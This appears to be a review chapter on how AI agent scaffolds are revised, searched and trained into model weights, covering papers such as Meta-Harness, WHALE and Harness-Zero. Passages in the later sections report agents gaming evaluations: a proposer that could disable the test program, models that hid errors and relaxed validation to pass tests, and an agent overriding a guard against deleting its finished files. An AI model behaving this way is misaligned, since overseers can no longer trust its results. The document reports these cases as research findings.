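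*Harness Continual Learning* (Kang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calls this "harness-level forgetting", or scaffold-level forgetting here. A change to the scaffold makes the agent lose behaviour that used to be reliable, although the model's weights are the same. The cause can be hard to find because the scaffold's parts affect one another. For example, a new memory can displace one that an older task relied on.

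Their system tests each proposed update before adopting it. It keeps a set of earlier cases, called anchors, which the component that proposes updates can't see. If $q(H,a)$ is 1 when scaffold $H$ solves anchor $a$ and 0 when it doesn't, the loss from replacing the current scaffold $H$ with a candidate $\tilde H$ is

$$D = \sum_{a} \mathbf{1}\big[\,q(H,a)=1 \ \text{and}\ q(\tilde H,a)=0\,\big]$$

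The system adopts the candidate only if it does better on the current task, produces valid output and has a loss $D$ no greater than a limit $B$. Suppose the current scaffold solves 60 of 80 anchors, and a candidate solves 66 but fails two of those 60. Its loss is 2, even though it solves six more anchors overall, so it would exceed a limit of 0 or 1 but meet a limit of 3.

An anchor offers protection only if the current scaffold solves it. A language model selects the anchors and prioritizes failures and fragile cases, so some offer none at first. For `go_to`, a useful anchor would be a southward trip over the ledge.

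Kang and colleagues compared a strict version ($B=0$) with one with no limit on losses. In the table, forgetting is the average drop, in percentage points, from the best score on each earlier task to its final score.

| Tasks and model | Score without learning | Strict: final score (forgetting) | No limit: final score (forgetting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 47.1 | 61.7 (2.6) | 63.0 (10.9) |
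| Reasoning, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 63.7 | 70.7 (0.3) | 76.1 (0.4) |
| Reasoning, Qwen3.6-27B | 62.0 | 62.0 (1.3) | 66.2 (7.9) |
| Images, Qwen3.6-27B | 46.8 | 68.9 (0.2) | 68.0 (0.8) |

The strict version forgot less in every row, but it had the higher final score only on the image tasks. With Qwen3.6-27B on reasoning, its final score was no better than that of the model without learning. Rejecting every update that breaks an old case also means rejecting many useful updates.

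A separate experiment with another DeepSeek model suggests that allowing a small loss is better than allowing none. The final score was 61.3% with a limit of zero, 63.5% with a limit of one, 62.0% with a limit of three and 60.1% with no limit. Forgetting rose steadily from 0.4 to 3.5 points as the limit loosened. There was some forgetting even with a limit of zero, because a finite set of anchors can't cover every earlier ability.

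The ALFWorld result is weaker than the paper's text suggests. The text gives 55.56% as the best rival score, but the table lists MemRL, a memory-based method, at 60.68%. When the scores are converted back into test episodes, both versions of Harness Continual Learning solved 81 of 134 and MemRL solved 80. MemRL also forgot less than the strict version.

This kind of check is difficult during play because, unlike rerunning a set of reasoning questions, replaying an old case in an interactive game such as ALFWorld can disturb the current one. In ALFWorld and Minecraft, Kang and colleagues therefore had a language model read the records of past tasks and judge whether to accept each update. The judge has no record of the updated scaffold attempting the old tasks, so it could easily miss a problem like the one with the ledge. In Minecraft, the version with no limit completed all 50 tasks in a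 sequence where the unchanging scaffold stalled after 15. But the researchers didn't systematically repeat the completed tasks, so we don't know how much the agent had forgotten.

The agent could test the new `go_to` in a saved copy of the game, trying it from above and below the ledge, and then return to its current position. If the game can't be copied, the agent can at least keep the old version of the skill and restore it if the new one fails.

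### Weak models and extra machinery

Self-revision can also make a weak model play worse. In Pokémon Emerald, Gemini Flash-Lite reached 20% of the milestones with the minimal scaffold but only 3% to 13% with Continual Harness. Karten and colleagues acknowledge that their system works best with strong frontier models and want to reduce that dependence.

A model in this scaffold has to play the game, write working code, decide what to remember and choose the right skill at the right time, so it makes more kinds of mistake than a model that only presses buttons. For example, it may save a faulty skill and keep using it.

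Writing good updates and using them well are also different abilities. According to the web page *Harness Self-Evolution*, a 2026 study by Lin and colleagues found that neither ability reliably predicts the other or how well a model solves tasks on its own. A weak model might therefore benefit from updates it couldn't have written.

Kang and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B, a small model. It averaged 35.1% on four tasks when it proposed its own updates and 45.8% when the larger Qwen3.6-27B proposed them. In both cases the small model answered every question itself, taking about ten seconds each. When the larger model helped with every question by planning the work and choosing memories and tools, the average was 44.8% and each question took 39 seconds. For a developer who has to run a cheap model, paying for a stronger one to write occasional revisions looks like the better use of money,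 though these tasks were question sets, not long games.

### What people still write

The agent learns the contents of Continual Harness's four parts, but people chose the parts and what each would hold. They also wrote the Refiner's instructions and set its schedule. For ARC-AGI-3, Karten and colleagues added confidence levels, had the Refiner run after every completed level and every game over, and changed when the scaffold rebuilds the prompt. People made these revisions too, although the revisions contain no facts about a particular game.

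In Pokémon, hand-written code also draws the text map from the game's memory. If that code gives ledges their own symbol, the agent may never get stuck below one. The ARC-AGI-3 version gave less of this help, and its map did not even have a key to the colours.

People also write the tests used to decide whether an update is an improvement, and an agent may learn more about the test than about the task. In one of Kang and colleagues' image tasks, the model has to draw a box around an object described in a sentence. The answer counts only if the box is in a valid format and overlaps enough with the correct one. Qwen3.5-4B scored 0% without learning and 87.6% afterwards. It probably could locate most of the objects from the start and mainly learned how to write down the box. Learning the format is useful, but a developer could have supplied it in one sentence. This task accounts for more than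 three quarters of the model's average gain across the four image tasks.

Continual Harness comes closest to changing its own structure through sub-agents, since the agent can create a helper for a function that nobody planned. But the agent can't add a fifth editable part or have the Refiner check a new skill before using it. For example, rewriting the four existing parts can't make the scaffold automatically test a new `go_to` against the old one.

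## Searching for new module arrangements between runs

Scaffold search can make the structural changes that Continual Harness can't, such as adding a module or changing how the modules work together. It runs the agent on a set of tasks, has a language model propose changes to the scaffold, tests each candidate and keeps the best one. Many papers call this "harness evolution". The tasks used to choose the best candidate are the search set. A fair test of that candidate needs a held-out set of tasks that weren't used to choose it.

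Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, define the best scaffold for a frozen model as the one with the highest expected reward. In simplified notation, the search tries to find the scaffold $H$ with the largest value of

$$J(H) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x, \tau_H)\,\big]$$

where $x$ is a task drawn from the range the agent might meet, $\tau_H$ is the record of one attempt at it with scaffold $H$, and $r$ is the reward for that attempt. The search can't measure this expectation. It measures an average over the search set, so it may pick a scaffold that suits only those tasks.

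### Seven iterations of one search

Meta-Harness uses Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, as the proposer, which suggests changes. Each earlier candidate has a folder containing its code, its scores and the full record of its attempts, and the proposer searches these files. In one run on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of 89 long command-line tasks, it read a median of 82 files per iteration. The run started from Terminus-KIRA, a hand-built scaffold for this benchmark.

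| Iteration | Change | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 64.4% |
| 1 | Remove stray markers from terminal output, break loops, add a prompt about cleaning up | 58.9% |
| 2 | Also simplify how the agent confirms it has finished; keep the new prompt | 57.8% |
| 3 | Keep the marker and loop fixes, restore the old prompt | 63.3% |
| 4–6 | Change the finishing logic, soften the clean-up prompt, wait longer for output | Below the start |
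| 7 | Describe the environment before the first model call | Best so far |

After two failures, the proposer noticed that both candidates contained the new prompt. It concluded that the prompt's clean-up instructions had led the agent to delete files it still needed, and tested this by restoring the old prompt. After six failures, it stopped changing the existing logic and added about 80 lines of code. Before the agent starts, the new code runs one shell command that lists the working directory, the files in `/app`, the installed programming languages and package managers, and the available memory. It puts the output in the first prompt, which saves the agent two to four turns of exploring its environment.

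This is a small structural change, since it adds a step that passes new information to the model. It would be useful in many command-line environments, although the choice of `/app` suits this benchmark.

The proposer's reasoning is sensible, but the evidence behind it is weak. The four published percentages match 58, 53, 52 and 57 passes in 90 attempts. The first candidate therefore passed only five fewer attempts than the original, and chance could easily produce that difference.

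### From fixed slots to whole programs

**AgentSquare** (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2024) allows the least change. It sorts the components of 16 published agents into planning, reasoning, tool-use and memory modules. Modules of the same type have the same inputs and outputs, so they can be swapped, which gives 1,050 combinations. A language model uses the scores of earlier combinations to pick promising ones, and also writes new code for individual modules.

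For ALFWorld, AgentSquare's search kept the memory module from Generative Agents and wrote new planning and reasoning modules. The new modules mostly merge known techniques. One written for WebShop combines voting and refinement, which were both already available to the search. It asks the model for three answers to the same prompt, takes the most common and has the model refine it. AgentSquare can leave a slot empty, but it can't add a fifth type of module or change the overall order of steps, so it mainly learns what each module contains.

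*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024) searches over code instead of filling module slots. A "meta agent" reads an archive of earlier agents, describes a new idea and writes a single function, `forward`, that defines the whole agent. It checks twice that the design is new, and the search then scores the agent on validation tasks. This search can invent any module that code can express, but it has far more possibilities to explore. When Shang and colleagues ran it with the same token budget as AgentSquare, its best agent solved 54.3% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 69.5% for AgentSquare and 62.0% for random combinations of existing modules. They acknowledge that searching all possible code may need more iterations.

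**Meta-Harness** also rewrites whole programs, but its proposer can read the full record of each attempt as well as the score. The records helped in a text-classification experiment, where the best candidate reached 56.7% on the search set when the proposer had the full records, 41.3% when it had only code and scores, and 38.7% when it had code, scores and written summaries.

One scaffold from that experiment, Draft Verification, is among the clearest examples of a new arrangement. The model first predicts a label from the five most similar labelled examples. The scaffold then retrieves five examples with that label and five with other labels, and prompts the model to keep or change its prediction. The second search is therefore meant to find evidence against the first prediction. Despite its new arrangement, Draft Verification scored only 40.1% on the test set, while a scaffold that makes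 one call with a longer, better-organised prompt scored 48.6%.

**Agentic Harness Engineering** (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts with an agent that has a single shell tool and lets the proposer edit seven types of component: the system prompt, tool descriptions, tool code, skills, sub-agents, long-term memory and middleware (code that runs before or after calls to the model or a tool). The proposer works mainly from another agent's reports on each task's failures, and can check them against the original records.

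In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent rendered a correct image, checked it, and then deleted it while tidying up. The proposer added a rule to the prompt and a guard to the shell tool. The guard records which files passed the agent's final check and blocks commands that would delete them. The agent overrode the block in a web-server task, so a later revision removed the override for finished work. The image deletion also makes the Meta-Harness proposer's suspicion about clean-up instructions more credible.

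The proposer wrote the guard, a new mechanism, in response to specific failures. Some of the scaffold's other ideas may be human designs that the search found and adapted. At the start of the search, a separate agent researched leading coding agents on the web and saved its findings for the proposer. It was instructed to look for ways to detect loops and check work before finishing, and the evolved scaffold does both.

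New structure may not account for most of the gain either. The full scaffold raised the pass rate from 69.7% to 77.0%. Adding only its long-term memory of 12 lessons to the starting scaffold raised it to 75.3%. The new tool code alone raised it to 73.0% and the middleware alone to 71.9%, while the new system prompt alone lowered it to 67.4%.

*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the agent propose changes to its own scaffolding. The system groups failures by cause, and the model writes several different edits to address them. It can make only small edits at marked points in a configuration file. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier coding agent that edits its own code, is more open-ended.

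Most surviving edits fill slots that people had prepared. The starting file already had a policy for interrupting long runs, but it was switched off. MiniMax M2.5 turned it on, set a limit of 50 tool messages and wrote an instruction to stop repeating a failed approach. Qwen3.5 went slightly further and added middleware that tells the model to create the missing file when a tool call fails.

*Adaptive Auto-Harness* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) works on a continuing stream of tasks and divides the proposer's work among agents that analyse failures, research explanations, build changes and verify them. It can also keep several versions of the scaffold and have a model choose one for each task. People designed these roles and the method for choosing a version, while the search supplies the prompts, skills and tools.

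### Reported gains

| Method and benchmark | Comparison | Result | Held-out tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSquare, ALFWorld | Best hand-made agent: 56.7% | 69.5% | No separate set described |
| Meta-Harness, text classification | ACE: 40.9% | 48.6% | Yes |
| Meta-Harness, olympiad-level maths | No retrieval: 34.1% | 38.8% | Yes |
| Meta-Harness, Terminal-Bench 2 | Terminus-KIRA: 74.7% | 76.4% | No |
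| Agentic Harness Engineering, Terminal-Bench 2 | Starting scaffold: 69.7% | 77.0% | No |
| Agentic Harness Engineering, SWE-bench Verified | Starting scaffold: 75.2% | 75.6% | Yes |
| Self-Harness with GLM-5, AppWorld | Starting scaffold: 41.1% | 77.8% | Partly |
| Adaptive Auto-Harness, prediction markets | Fixed scaffold: 22.2% | 80.9% | Each task was new when attempted |

The gains were smallest on the most demanding tests. Lin and colleagues' scaffold solved about two more of the 500 software-repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified than the scaffold it started from, though it used 12% fewer tokens. In maths, Meta-Harness wrote a program that sorts problems by subject and retrieves solved examples differently for each subject. The program beat ordinary keyword retrieval by 1.3 points. Lee and colleagues describe all five models in this test as held-out, but they had used one of them, GPT-OSS-20B,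 to select the scaffold.

AgentSquare's reported gain of 17.2% over the best human-designed agents is a relative improvement, averaged over six benchmarks and two models. Recalculated from the published scores, the gain is about 23% for GPT-3.5 and 11% for GPT-4o. Random combinations of existing modules also beat the best human-designed agent on four of the six benchmarks with GPT-4o. Much of the benefit therefore came from having a good collection of human-designed modules and trying combinations of them.

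Self-Harness reports improvements for all nine pairs of model and benchmark, on both the tasks the proposer learned from and those it never saw. But the unseen tasks helped decide which edits to keep. If $\Delta_{\text{in}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{out}}$ are the changes in the number of passes on the two sets, the system accepts an edit only when

$$\Delta_{\text{in}} \ge 0, \qquad \Delta_{\text{out}} \ge 0, \qquad \max(\Delta_{\text{in}}, \Delta_{\text{out}}) > 0$$

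This rule rejects an edit that gains five passes on one set but loses one on the other. The rule is sensible, but it uses both sets to select edits, which makes improvement on both likely, so the "held-out" scores aren't an independent test. GLM-5's gain of almost 37 points on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks across several simulated apps, is still too large for this selection to explain.

Most of the 59-point gain on prediction markets came from trading more often. An agent that declines to trade gets no credit, and the fixed scaffold traded in only 31.5% of markets, compared with 97.9% for the evolved one. The search also improved the agent's judgement. When it traded, the evolved scaffold was right 82.6% of the time, up from about 70% for the fixed one. On a stream of security challenges, where abstaining isn't an issue, the success rate rose from 37.2% to 50.2%.

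### Noisy scores

Scaffold search compares many candidates and keeps the highest score, so it tends to select lucky ones. Suppose ten scaffolds all have a true pass rate of 70%, and each makes 178 independent attempts, the number in one iteration of Agentic Harness Engineering. Their scores will have a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{178}} \approx 3.4 \text{ points}$$

and the best of the ten will score about 75% on average. The real noise is smaller, because agents nearly always solve some tasks and nearly always fail others. But luck could still account for a fair part of the 7.3-point gain, which amounts to 13 more passes. It probably doesn't explain all of it, since the same scaffold also improved scores in all five tests with other models or reasoning settings, by 2.3 to 10.1 points.

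Lin and colleagues attempt every task at least twice per iteration and make the proposer predict which tasks each edit will fix or break. The system checks these predictions in the next iteration and can undo edits that didn't work. About a third of the predicted fixes came true, roughly five times the rate for random guesses. The proposer was much worse at predicting harm: only 5 of its 43 warnings came true, and it missed 40 tasks that did get worse. Rerunning the old tasks is therefore a much better way to check whether an edit is safe than relying on the proposer's explanation.

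On a stream of tasks, an improvement can also fade. Liu and colleagues adapted several earlier methods to their streams, and four of the 16 runs ended below the fixed scaffold. In the prediction markets, one run went from almost 20 points ahead of the scaffold to more than 20 behind. Over the same period, its instructions doubled in length and the share of markets in which it traded fell from 47.2% to 3.5%.

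### Cost and the need for a strong proposer

Most of the cost of a search comes from testing candidates. AgentSquare's search on ALFWorld with GPT-4o took 15 iterations at about $14 each, or roughly $210 in total. To reduce cost, it used a language model to predict the scores of new combinations, at about 0.025% of the price of a full test. Agentic Harness Engineering ran ten iterations of 178 attempts in about 32 hours, allowing up to an hour per attempt. Lee and colleagues recommend quickly checking that a candidate runs at all before a full evaluation.

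The proposer also has to be good at programming. Lee and colleagues think their method became practical only in early 2026, when coding agents improved. They tested it with only one proposer. *HERO* (2026) reports that another team used the method with GPT-5 and kept the original scaffold whenever no candidate did better. In Adaptive Auto-Harness, Opus 4.6 revises the scaffold for the weaker Sonnet 4.6.

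A stronger proposer makes it harder to tell what the agent learned from feedback, because the proposer can write its own knowledge into the scaffold, much as GPT-5.6's manuals helped Gemini in ARC-AGI-3. Self-Harness avoids this by using the same model as proposer and agent, and even the fairly small Qwen3.5-35B-A3B roughly doubled its overall pass rate on all three benchmarks. Another option is to train a model to edit its own scaffold. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way performed comparably to Meta-Harness on text classification.

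### What people still choose

The final Terminal-Bench scaffold from Meta-Harness inherits its tool calls, output limit and completion checklist from Terminus-KIRA. The search added only the description of the environment. Lin and colleagues start from a single shell tool, which makes it easier to see what the search contributed.

Lee and colleagues advise choosing tasks that the starting scaffold finds hard, and few enough of them to allow about 50 full evaluations. A search can fix only the failures that its tasks expose. In Agentic Harness Engineering, 55 of the 89 tasks were of medium difficulty, and the final scaffold scored 53.3% on the hard tasks, compared with 63.3% for the version with only the new memory.

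In the prediction markets, a search that selects for accuracy would rank a policy that loses money above one that makes money. A simple policy of following the crowd was right in 72.0% of all markets but lost $5,348. The fixed scaffold made $403, although it was right in only 22.2% of markets because it rarely traded.

People set up the search procedure by writing the proposer's instructions, deciding what it can read and setting the rule for accepting edits. Lee and colleagues found that improving the instructions affected the quality of the search more than changing the number of iterations or candidates. People also have to limit what the proposer can change. Lin and colleagues let their proposer edit only the scaffold's files, because otherwise it could raise the score by disabling the test program or switching to a stronger model.

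## Training learned structure into the model's weights

Scaffold search leaves the model unchanged and improves the code around it. A developer can instead train the model until it does the same work without that code. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the best and most general scaffolding ideas will end up inside models this way. Its example is chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Researchers outside OpenAI first prompted GPT-3 to do this. OpenAI then developed the idea and released o1, a model trained to reason without such a prompt.

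Chain-of-thought is a single success picked after the fact, so it is weak evidence of a general trend. It was also an unusually good candidate for training because it contains no facts about any environment, helps with many kinds of task, and improves answers that a program can often check. A payoff matrix for one game would be much less useful to a general model. Other general ideas have stayed in code so far, including the retained reasoning and compaction that raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 25 points. Even a model trained to reason needs a scaffold to carry its reasoning from one turn to the next.

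### Training the model and the scaffold together

One version of Continual Harness trains the open model Gemma-4 while the scaffold keeps changing. The model plays for 256 steps, process rewards score individual steps, and a stronger teacher model supplies corrections. Fine-tuning on the corrected play then updates the weights, and the game continues without a reset. The training data therefore follow the agent's progress, but a stuck agent mostly collects examples of being stuck. The corrections also add the teacher's own knowledge, so an improvement over the untrained Gemma-4 wouldn't come from the game's feedback alone. A control run with a Qwen model failed, so the loop may not work with every open model.

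Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *WHALE*, ran a more controlled test of joint training. Meta-Harness looks for the scaffold with the highest expected reward, while WHALE looks for the best combination of scaffold and weights. It alternates between two phases:

1. With the scaffold fixed, the model attempts each training question eight times, and fine-tuning uses only the correct attempts.
2. With the model fixed, Meta-Harness searches for a better scaffold, scoring each candidate on 256 questions.

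The tasks were answering questions with a search tool, solving maths problems with Python, and solving chess puzzles. The models were small, with 2 or 4 billion parameters. On all three tasks, WHALE beat the better of weight training alone and scaffold search alone by 7.7 to 10.1 percentage points.

The component that limited the agent depended on the task. In question answering, scaffold search matched the best result of weight training with about 6% as many attempts, not counting the proposer's computation. It raised the share of attempts that retrieved a document containing the answer from 27% to 61%. Weight training barely improved retrieval, but it taught the model to find the answer in a document once it was retrieved.

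In maths, the untrained model hit its length limit on 96% of attempts, and no scaffold could stop it from rambling. Scaffold search alone reached 0.42%, and weight training reached 15.42%. But after a little weight training, a short search raised the share of attempts with a readable final answer from 0.8% to 4.4%. With the untrained model, a search ten times as long had gained only 0.6 points.

The length of each phase also matters:

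| Schedule | Question answering | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| All weight training, then all scaffold search | 43.02% | 15.63% |
| 1.0 passes through the training data, then 10 search iterations, repeated | 45.93% | 24.79% |
| 0.6 passes, then 6 iterations, repeated | 48.34% | 24.79% |
| 0.2 passes, then 6 iterations, repeated | 50.09% | 28.33% |
| Switch when the training score stops improving | 52.82% | 26.46% |

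Kim and colleagues attribute the poor result in the first row to over-optimisation, in which long training fits the model closely to a scaffold that the search then replaces. In maths, the full search after weight training added only one correct answer in 480 attempts. Phases can also be too short. With only two search iterations per cycle, one maths run became unstable after adopting a scaffold that had scored well by luck and training the model on it.

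The absolute scores are probably too high, because WHALE returns the pair of model and scaffold that does best on the test questions. The single-component baselines' scores are also their best on the test, so the comparison is less biased than the absolute scores. The maths lead, 119 correct answers to 74, is too large for this selection to explain easily.

### Distilling a scaffold into the model

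WHALE's agent still needs its scaffold after training. *Harness-Zero* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a specialised scaffold only during training. The trained model, Qwen3.5-9B, then runs in a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line.

Simply imitating successful runs from the specialised scaffold doesn't work, since those runs use tools that the minimal one lacks. Harness-Zero gets around this with a reviewer:

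1. Another model, Kimi K3, builds a specialised scaffold from failures on the training tasks.
2. Harness-Zero rewrites that scaffold as private guidance for the reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol. A rule that used to block a risky action, for instance, becomes a warning to the reviewer.
3. The small model works in the minimal scaffold and proposes each step. The reviewer approves the step or replaces it with the smallest correction that follows the guidance.
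4. Fine-tuning uses the steps that were actually carried out, but not the reviewer's private notes.

If the small model declares a spreadsheet finished too early, the reviewer can replace that declaration with a command that checks the file. The command and its output then become part of the training record. The reviewer can't see the solution or inspect anything the small model hasn't seen.

| | Spreadsheets | AppWorld | Chemistry | Average |
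|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, minimal scaffold | 31.0% | 26.8% | 12.0% | 23.3% |
| Untrained, specialised scaffolds | 39.0% | 48.2% | 38.0% | 41.7% |
| Trained separately for each domain, minimal scaffold | 44.0% | 58.9% | 30.0% | 44.3% |
| Trained once for all three, minimal scaffold | 47.0% | 39.3% | 21.0% | 35.8% |

Training clearly moved much of the benefit into the weights. The evidence that it surpassed the specialised scaffolds is weaker. The 2.6-point difference comes from small test sets: 100 spreadsheet tasks, 100 chemistry tasks and 168 AppWorld tasks, scored as 56 groups of three. The result also requires three separate models, because the model trained for all three domains fell short of the specialised scaffolds on average.

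The chemistry model, which predicts which ingredients produce a given molecule, was the exception among the separately trained models. Its scaffold contained knowledge about reactions, code that validates molecules, and good working habits. Ye and colleagues conclude that habits are easier to train into a model than specialist knowledge.

They also tried other ways of producing the chemistry training records:

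| Who produced the records | Success on the training tasks | Trained model's test score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in the minimal scaffold | 52.0% | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in the specialised scaffold | 62.0% | 3% |
| Small model in the specialised scaffold | 39.4% | 12% |
| Small model, reviewer without guidance | 44.2% | 11% |
| Small model, reviewer with the correct answers | 98.6% | 15% |
| Small model, reviewer with the scaffold's guidance | 59.4% | 30% |

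Training the small model to copy a much stronger one left its score at 12%, the same as before training. The stronger model rarely made the small model's mistakes, so its records didn't show how to recover from them. Reviewers who knew the answers produced nearly perfect records, but training on these helped very little, probably because the reviewers' corrections jumped to the answer without showing how to find it. A developer who selects training records by success rate could therefore choose badly.

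### Training a model to edit scaffolds

Training can also improve the proposer in a scaffold search while the model that does the tasks stays frozen. In *Harness Learning Enables Generalizable Test-Time Adaptation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter proposer. It reads a task description, the current scaffold and a report of how that scaffold performed, then writes a change to the scaffold's code.

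During training, the proposer writes several edits for the same situation. Each edited scaffold runs on the same questions, and its reward $r_i$ is its score plus a small bonus for valid code. The training signal for edit $i$ is its advantage over the others:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r) + \delta}$$

where $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If four edits earn 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, training makes the last more likely and the first less likely, and it leaves the middle two about as they were.

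Zhang and colleagues also tested the proposer on 21 whole families of reasoning puzzles that they had excluded from training. On these, scaffolds averaged 0.32 after one edit by the untrained proposer and 0.62 after one by the trained proposer. The untrained proposer's average edit made the starting scaffold worse. The 35-billion-parameter teacher that had supplied example edits averaged 0.56, although it did better than the trained proposer when the comparison used only the best of eight edits.

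Part of this transfer may come from one widely useful technique, letting the frozen model solve a puzzle by writing and running code. Most of the loops the trained proposer wrote did this, and nearly half of the teacher's example edits did too. A separate question-answering experiment is harder to explain this way. In it, a proposer trained on one benchmark, HotpotQA, also improved scaffolds for two others. One of its typical edits gave the answering step the original passages while keeping summaries to guide the next search. On MuSiQue, one of the unseen benchmarks, the score averaged 0.15 after one edit and 0.27 after ten successive rounds.

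The proposer needs no further training for a new task, but it still needs graded practice questions. Training it on sequences of edits gave no consistent advantage over training on single edits. Sequence training still rewarded each edit for its immediate effect, so it couldn't credit an edit that would only help later, such as adding an empty memory.

### Moving to another scaffold

In one clear case from the chemistry experiment, training didn't carry over to a different scaffold. The model trained on GPT-5.6 Sol's runs in the specialised scaffold scored 3% in the minimal one, well below the untrained model. It kept calling tools that no longer existed, often until it ran out of turns.

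Training with several scaffolds might prevent this. Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, trained Qwen3-8B on recorded attempts from four coding scaffolds and tested it on 500 software repairs, in those scaffolds and in an unfamiliar minimal one. They calculated the advantage in two ways, by comparing attempts only within each scaffold and by pooling attempts across scaffolds. If every attempt at a task succeeds in scaffold A and fails in scaffold B, comparing within scaffolds gives no training signal, whereas pooling encourages whatever the model did in A, which may include habits that suit only A's tools.

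| | Gain in the four training scaffolds | Gain in the unfamiliar scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards compared within each scaffold | 0.48 points | −0.03 points |
| Rewards pooled across scaffolds | 0.77 points | 0.13 points |

Neither gain in the unfamiliar scaffold is distinguishable from zero. This is little evidence for or against transfer, because training had produced hardly any improvement that could transfer. The choice of scaffold affected success far more than training did, with average success ranging from 2.1% in Aider to 9.3% in OpenHands.

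*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on two models from Xiaomi, describes a much larger improvement. The models were trained with four small scaffolds and tested with others, including Codex, Claude Code and mini-swe-agent. The average success rate with those three rose from about 50% to 66% on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar scaffolds also narrowed. These results show that coding skill can carry over to unfamiliar scaffolds, but the higher scores alone don't show that training on several scaffolds caused the improvement. The Xiaomi models may have learned more about programming itself, while Qwen3-8B learned little overall from a fixed set of old attempts.

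High scores in the training scaffold may mean that the model has become better at programming, or only that it has become used to that scaffold's tools. A developer who plans to change scaffolds should therefore compare the trained and untrained models in a scaffold the trained model has never used.

### Weights or code

Harness-Zero's trained models used 27% to 86% fewer tokens per task than the untrained model with the specialised scaffolds. If training uses the equivalent of $T$ tokens and saves $s$ tokens per task, it breaks even after $T/s$ tasks. On spreadsheets the saving was about 300,000 tokens per task, so training that used the equivalent of a billion tokens (an invented figure) would break even after about 3,300 tasks. A developer who switches to a new base model before then has to repeat the training, whereas a scaffold may need only adjustments.

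Trained habits are also less reliable than code, which runs every time. Ye and colleagues looked for 28 behaviours that the untrained model had shown only with the specialised scaffold. On average, the trained models showed each behaviour in 82% of the cases where the scaffold had produced it. The trained models validated the final chemistry answer in 45 of 47 cases, but in AppWorld they checked that a change had taken effect in only 6 of 12. That is reliable enough for habits that usually help, but not for a spending limit, which has to stay in code.

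An agent can lose old abilities whether developers update its scaffold or train its weights. Kang and colleagues found that scaffold updates can break behaviour that used to work, even when the model is frozen. The damage is easier to repair in a scaffold, because a developer can delete one bad rule and keep the rest. Training spreads a lesson across many weights, so undoing it usually means returning to an earlier version of the whole model. Combining lessons from different domains in one model is also difficult. On AppWorld, the model that Ye and colleagues trained on all three domains scored almost 20 points lower than the one they trained on AppWorld alone.

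Training also makes it harder to see what an agent was given, because knowledge stored in the weights doesn't appear in the agent's prompts or modules. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a test of Gemini 3 on an earlier version of the benchmark, whose puzzles represent colours as numbers. The prompt didn't mention the benchmark or explain the numbers, yet the model's reasoning correctly matched them to colours, as in "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". ARC Prize takes this as strong evidence that the benchmark's data were well represented in training.

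Zhang and colleagues' method avoids part of this problem. The proposer's skill is stored in its weights, but its edits are ordinary code that a person can read, test and reject.

### Human design in the training process

Brooks objected to Sutton that learning moves human work elsewhere without eliminating it, and the objection applies to these methods. A developer who deletes advice from a prompt may put it back as a reward, a training environment or a teacher's correction.

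*MiMo-V2.6* shows how much design can go into a reward. For some coding tasks, the reward is

$$R = R^{\text{test}} \times S^{\text{sol}} \times S^{\text{beh}}$$

where $R^{\text{test}}$ is 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. The other two terms, each a grader model's score, cover the quality of the solution and how the agent worked. A passing program with scores of 0.8 and 0.5 earns 0.4. Another model writes the grading criteria for each task, but the developers decided that careful checking and respect for the existing code should count. On other tasks, a grader ranks the passing solutions by qualities such as making no unnecessary changes. Without that grader, models increasingly hid errors and relaxed validation to pass the tests. The developers also penalised long answers and malformed tool calls, and repaired environments in which an agent could cheat.

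*EnvHarness* tries to automate the design of training environments. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvHarness*, wrap an existing environment in code that changes what the agent experiences. In ALFWorld, where one task is to put a clean mug on a desk, the code can make three kinds of change:

- A Stage changes the starting position, for example by hiding the mug in a drawer.
- A Contract changes the allowed actions or the observations, for example by cutting the room description to two sentences.
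- A Chain adds another task, such as heating a potato afterwards.

A program called EnvRigger monitors the agent, diagnoses a weakness, and writes a Stage or Contract that targets it. It then uses new attempts to check that the task is still solvable and useful for learning. EnvRigger uses the same model as the agent, so it doesn't rely on a stronger teacher.

Most of the experiments used the changed environments to collect written skills for a frozen model. On unfamiliar types of ALFWorld task, the model succeeded 70.4% of the time with these skills, compared with 61.4% with skills from the original environments. When Huang and colleagues trained a model's weights instead, success rose from 81.4% to 87.9% on familiar task types but fell from 89.6% to 88.8% on unfamiliar ones. Training in the changed environments improved the model on the kinds of task it practised, with no sign of broader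 improvement in ALFWorld.

People still wrote the original environments, the tests of success, the three kinds of change and the criteria for accepting a change. A person can also tell EnvRigger which weakness to address, as in one example where the agent submitted software repairs without running the failing test. EnvRigger wrote a Contract that rejected untested submissions, and the agent's attempts produced a skill about testing before and after each change. The agent didn't discover this advice unaided, and a developer could have put it in the prompt in one sentence, though practice may make it more effective.

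| System | What people supplied | What another model supplied |
|---|---|---|
| WHALE | Questions, answer checks, first scaffold, limits on edits | Scaffold edits |
| Harness-Zero | Tasks, graders, instructions for improving the scaffold | Specialised scaffold and step-by-step corrections |
| Trained proposer | Task families, graders, reward for valid code | Example edits for the puzzles |
| EnvHarness | Environments, success tests, kinds of change | Nothing from a stronger model |

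A trained agent's inventory should include these entries and the scaffold used in training, even if the finished agent runs with almost no prompt.

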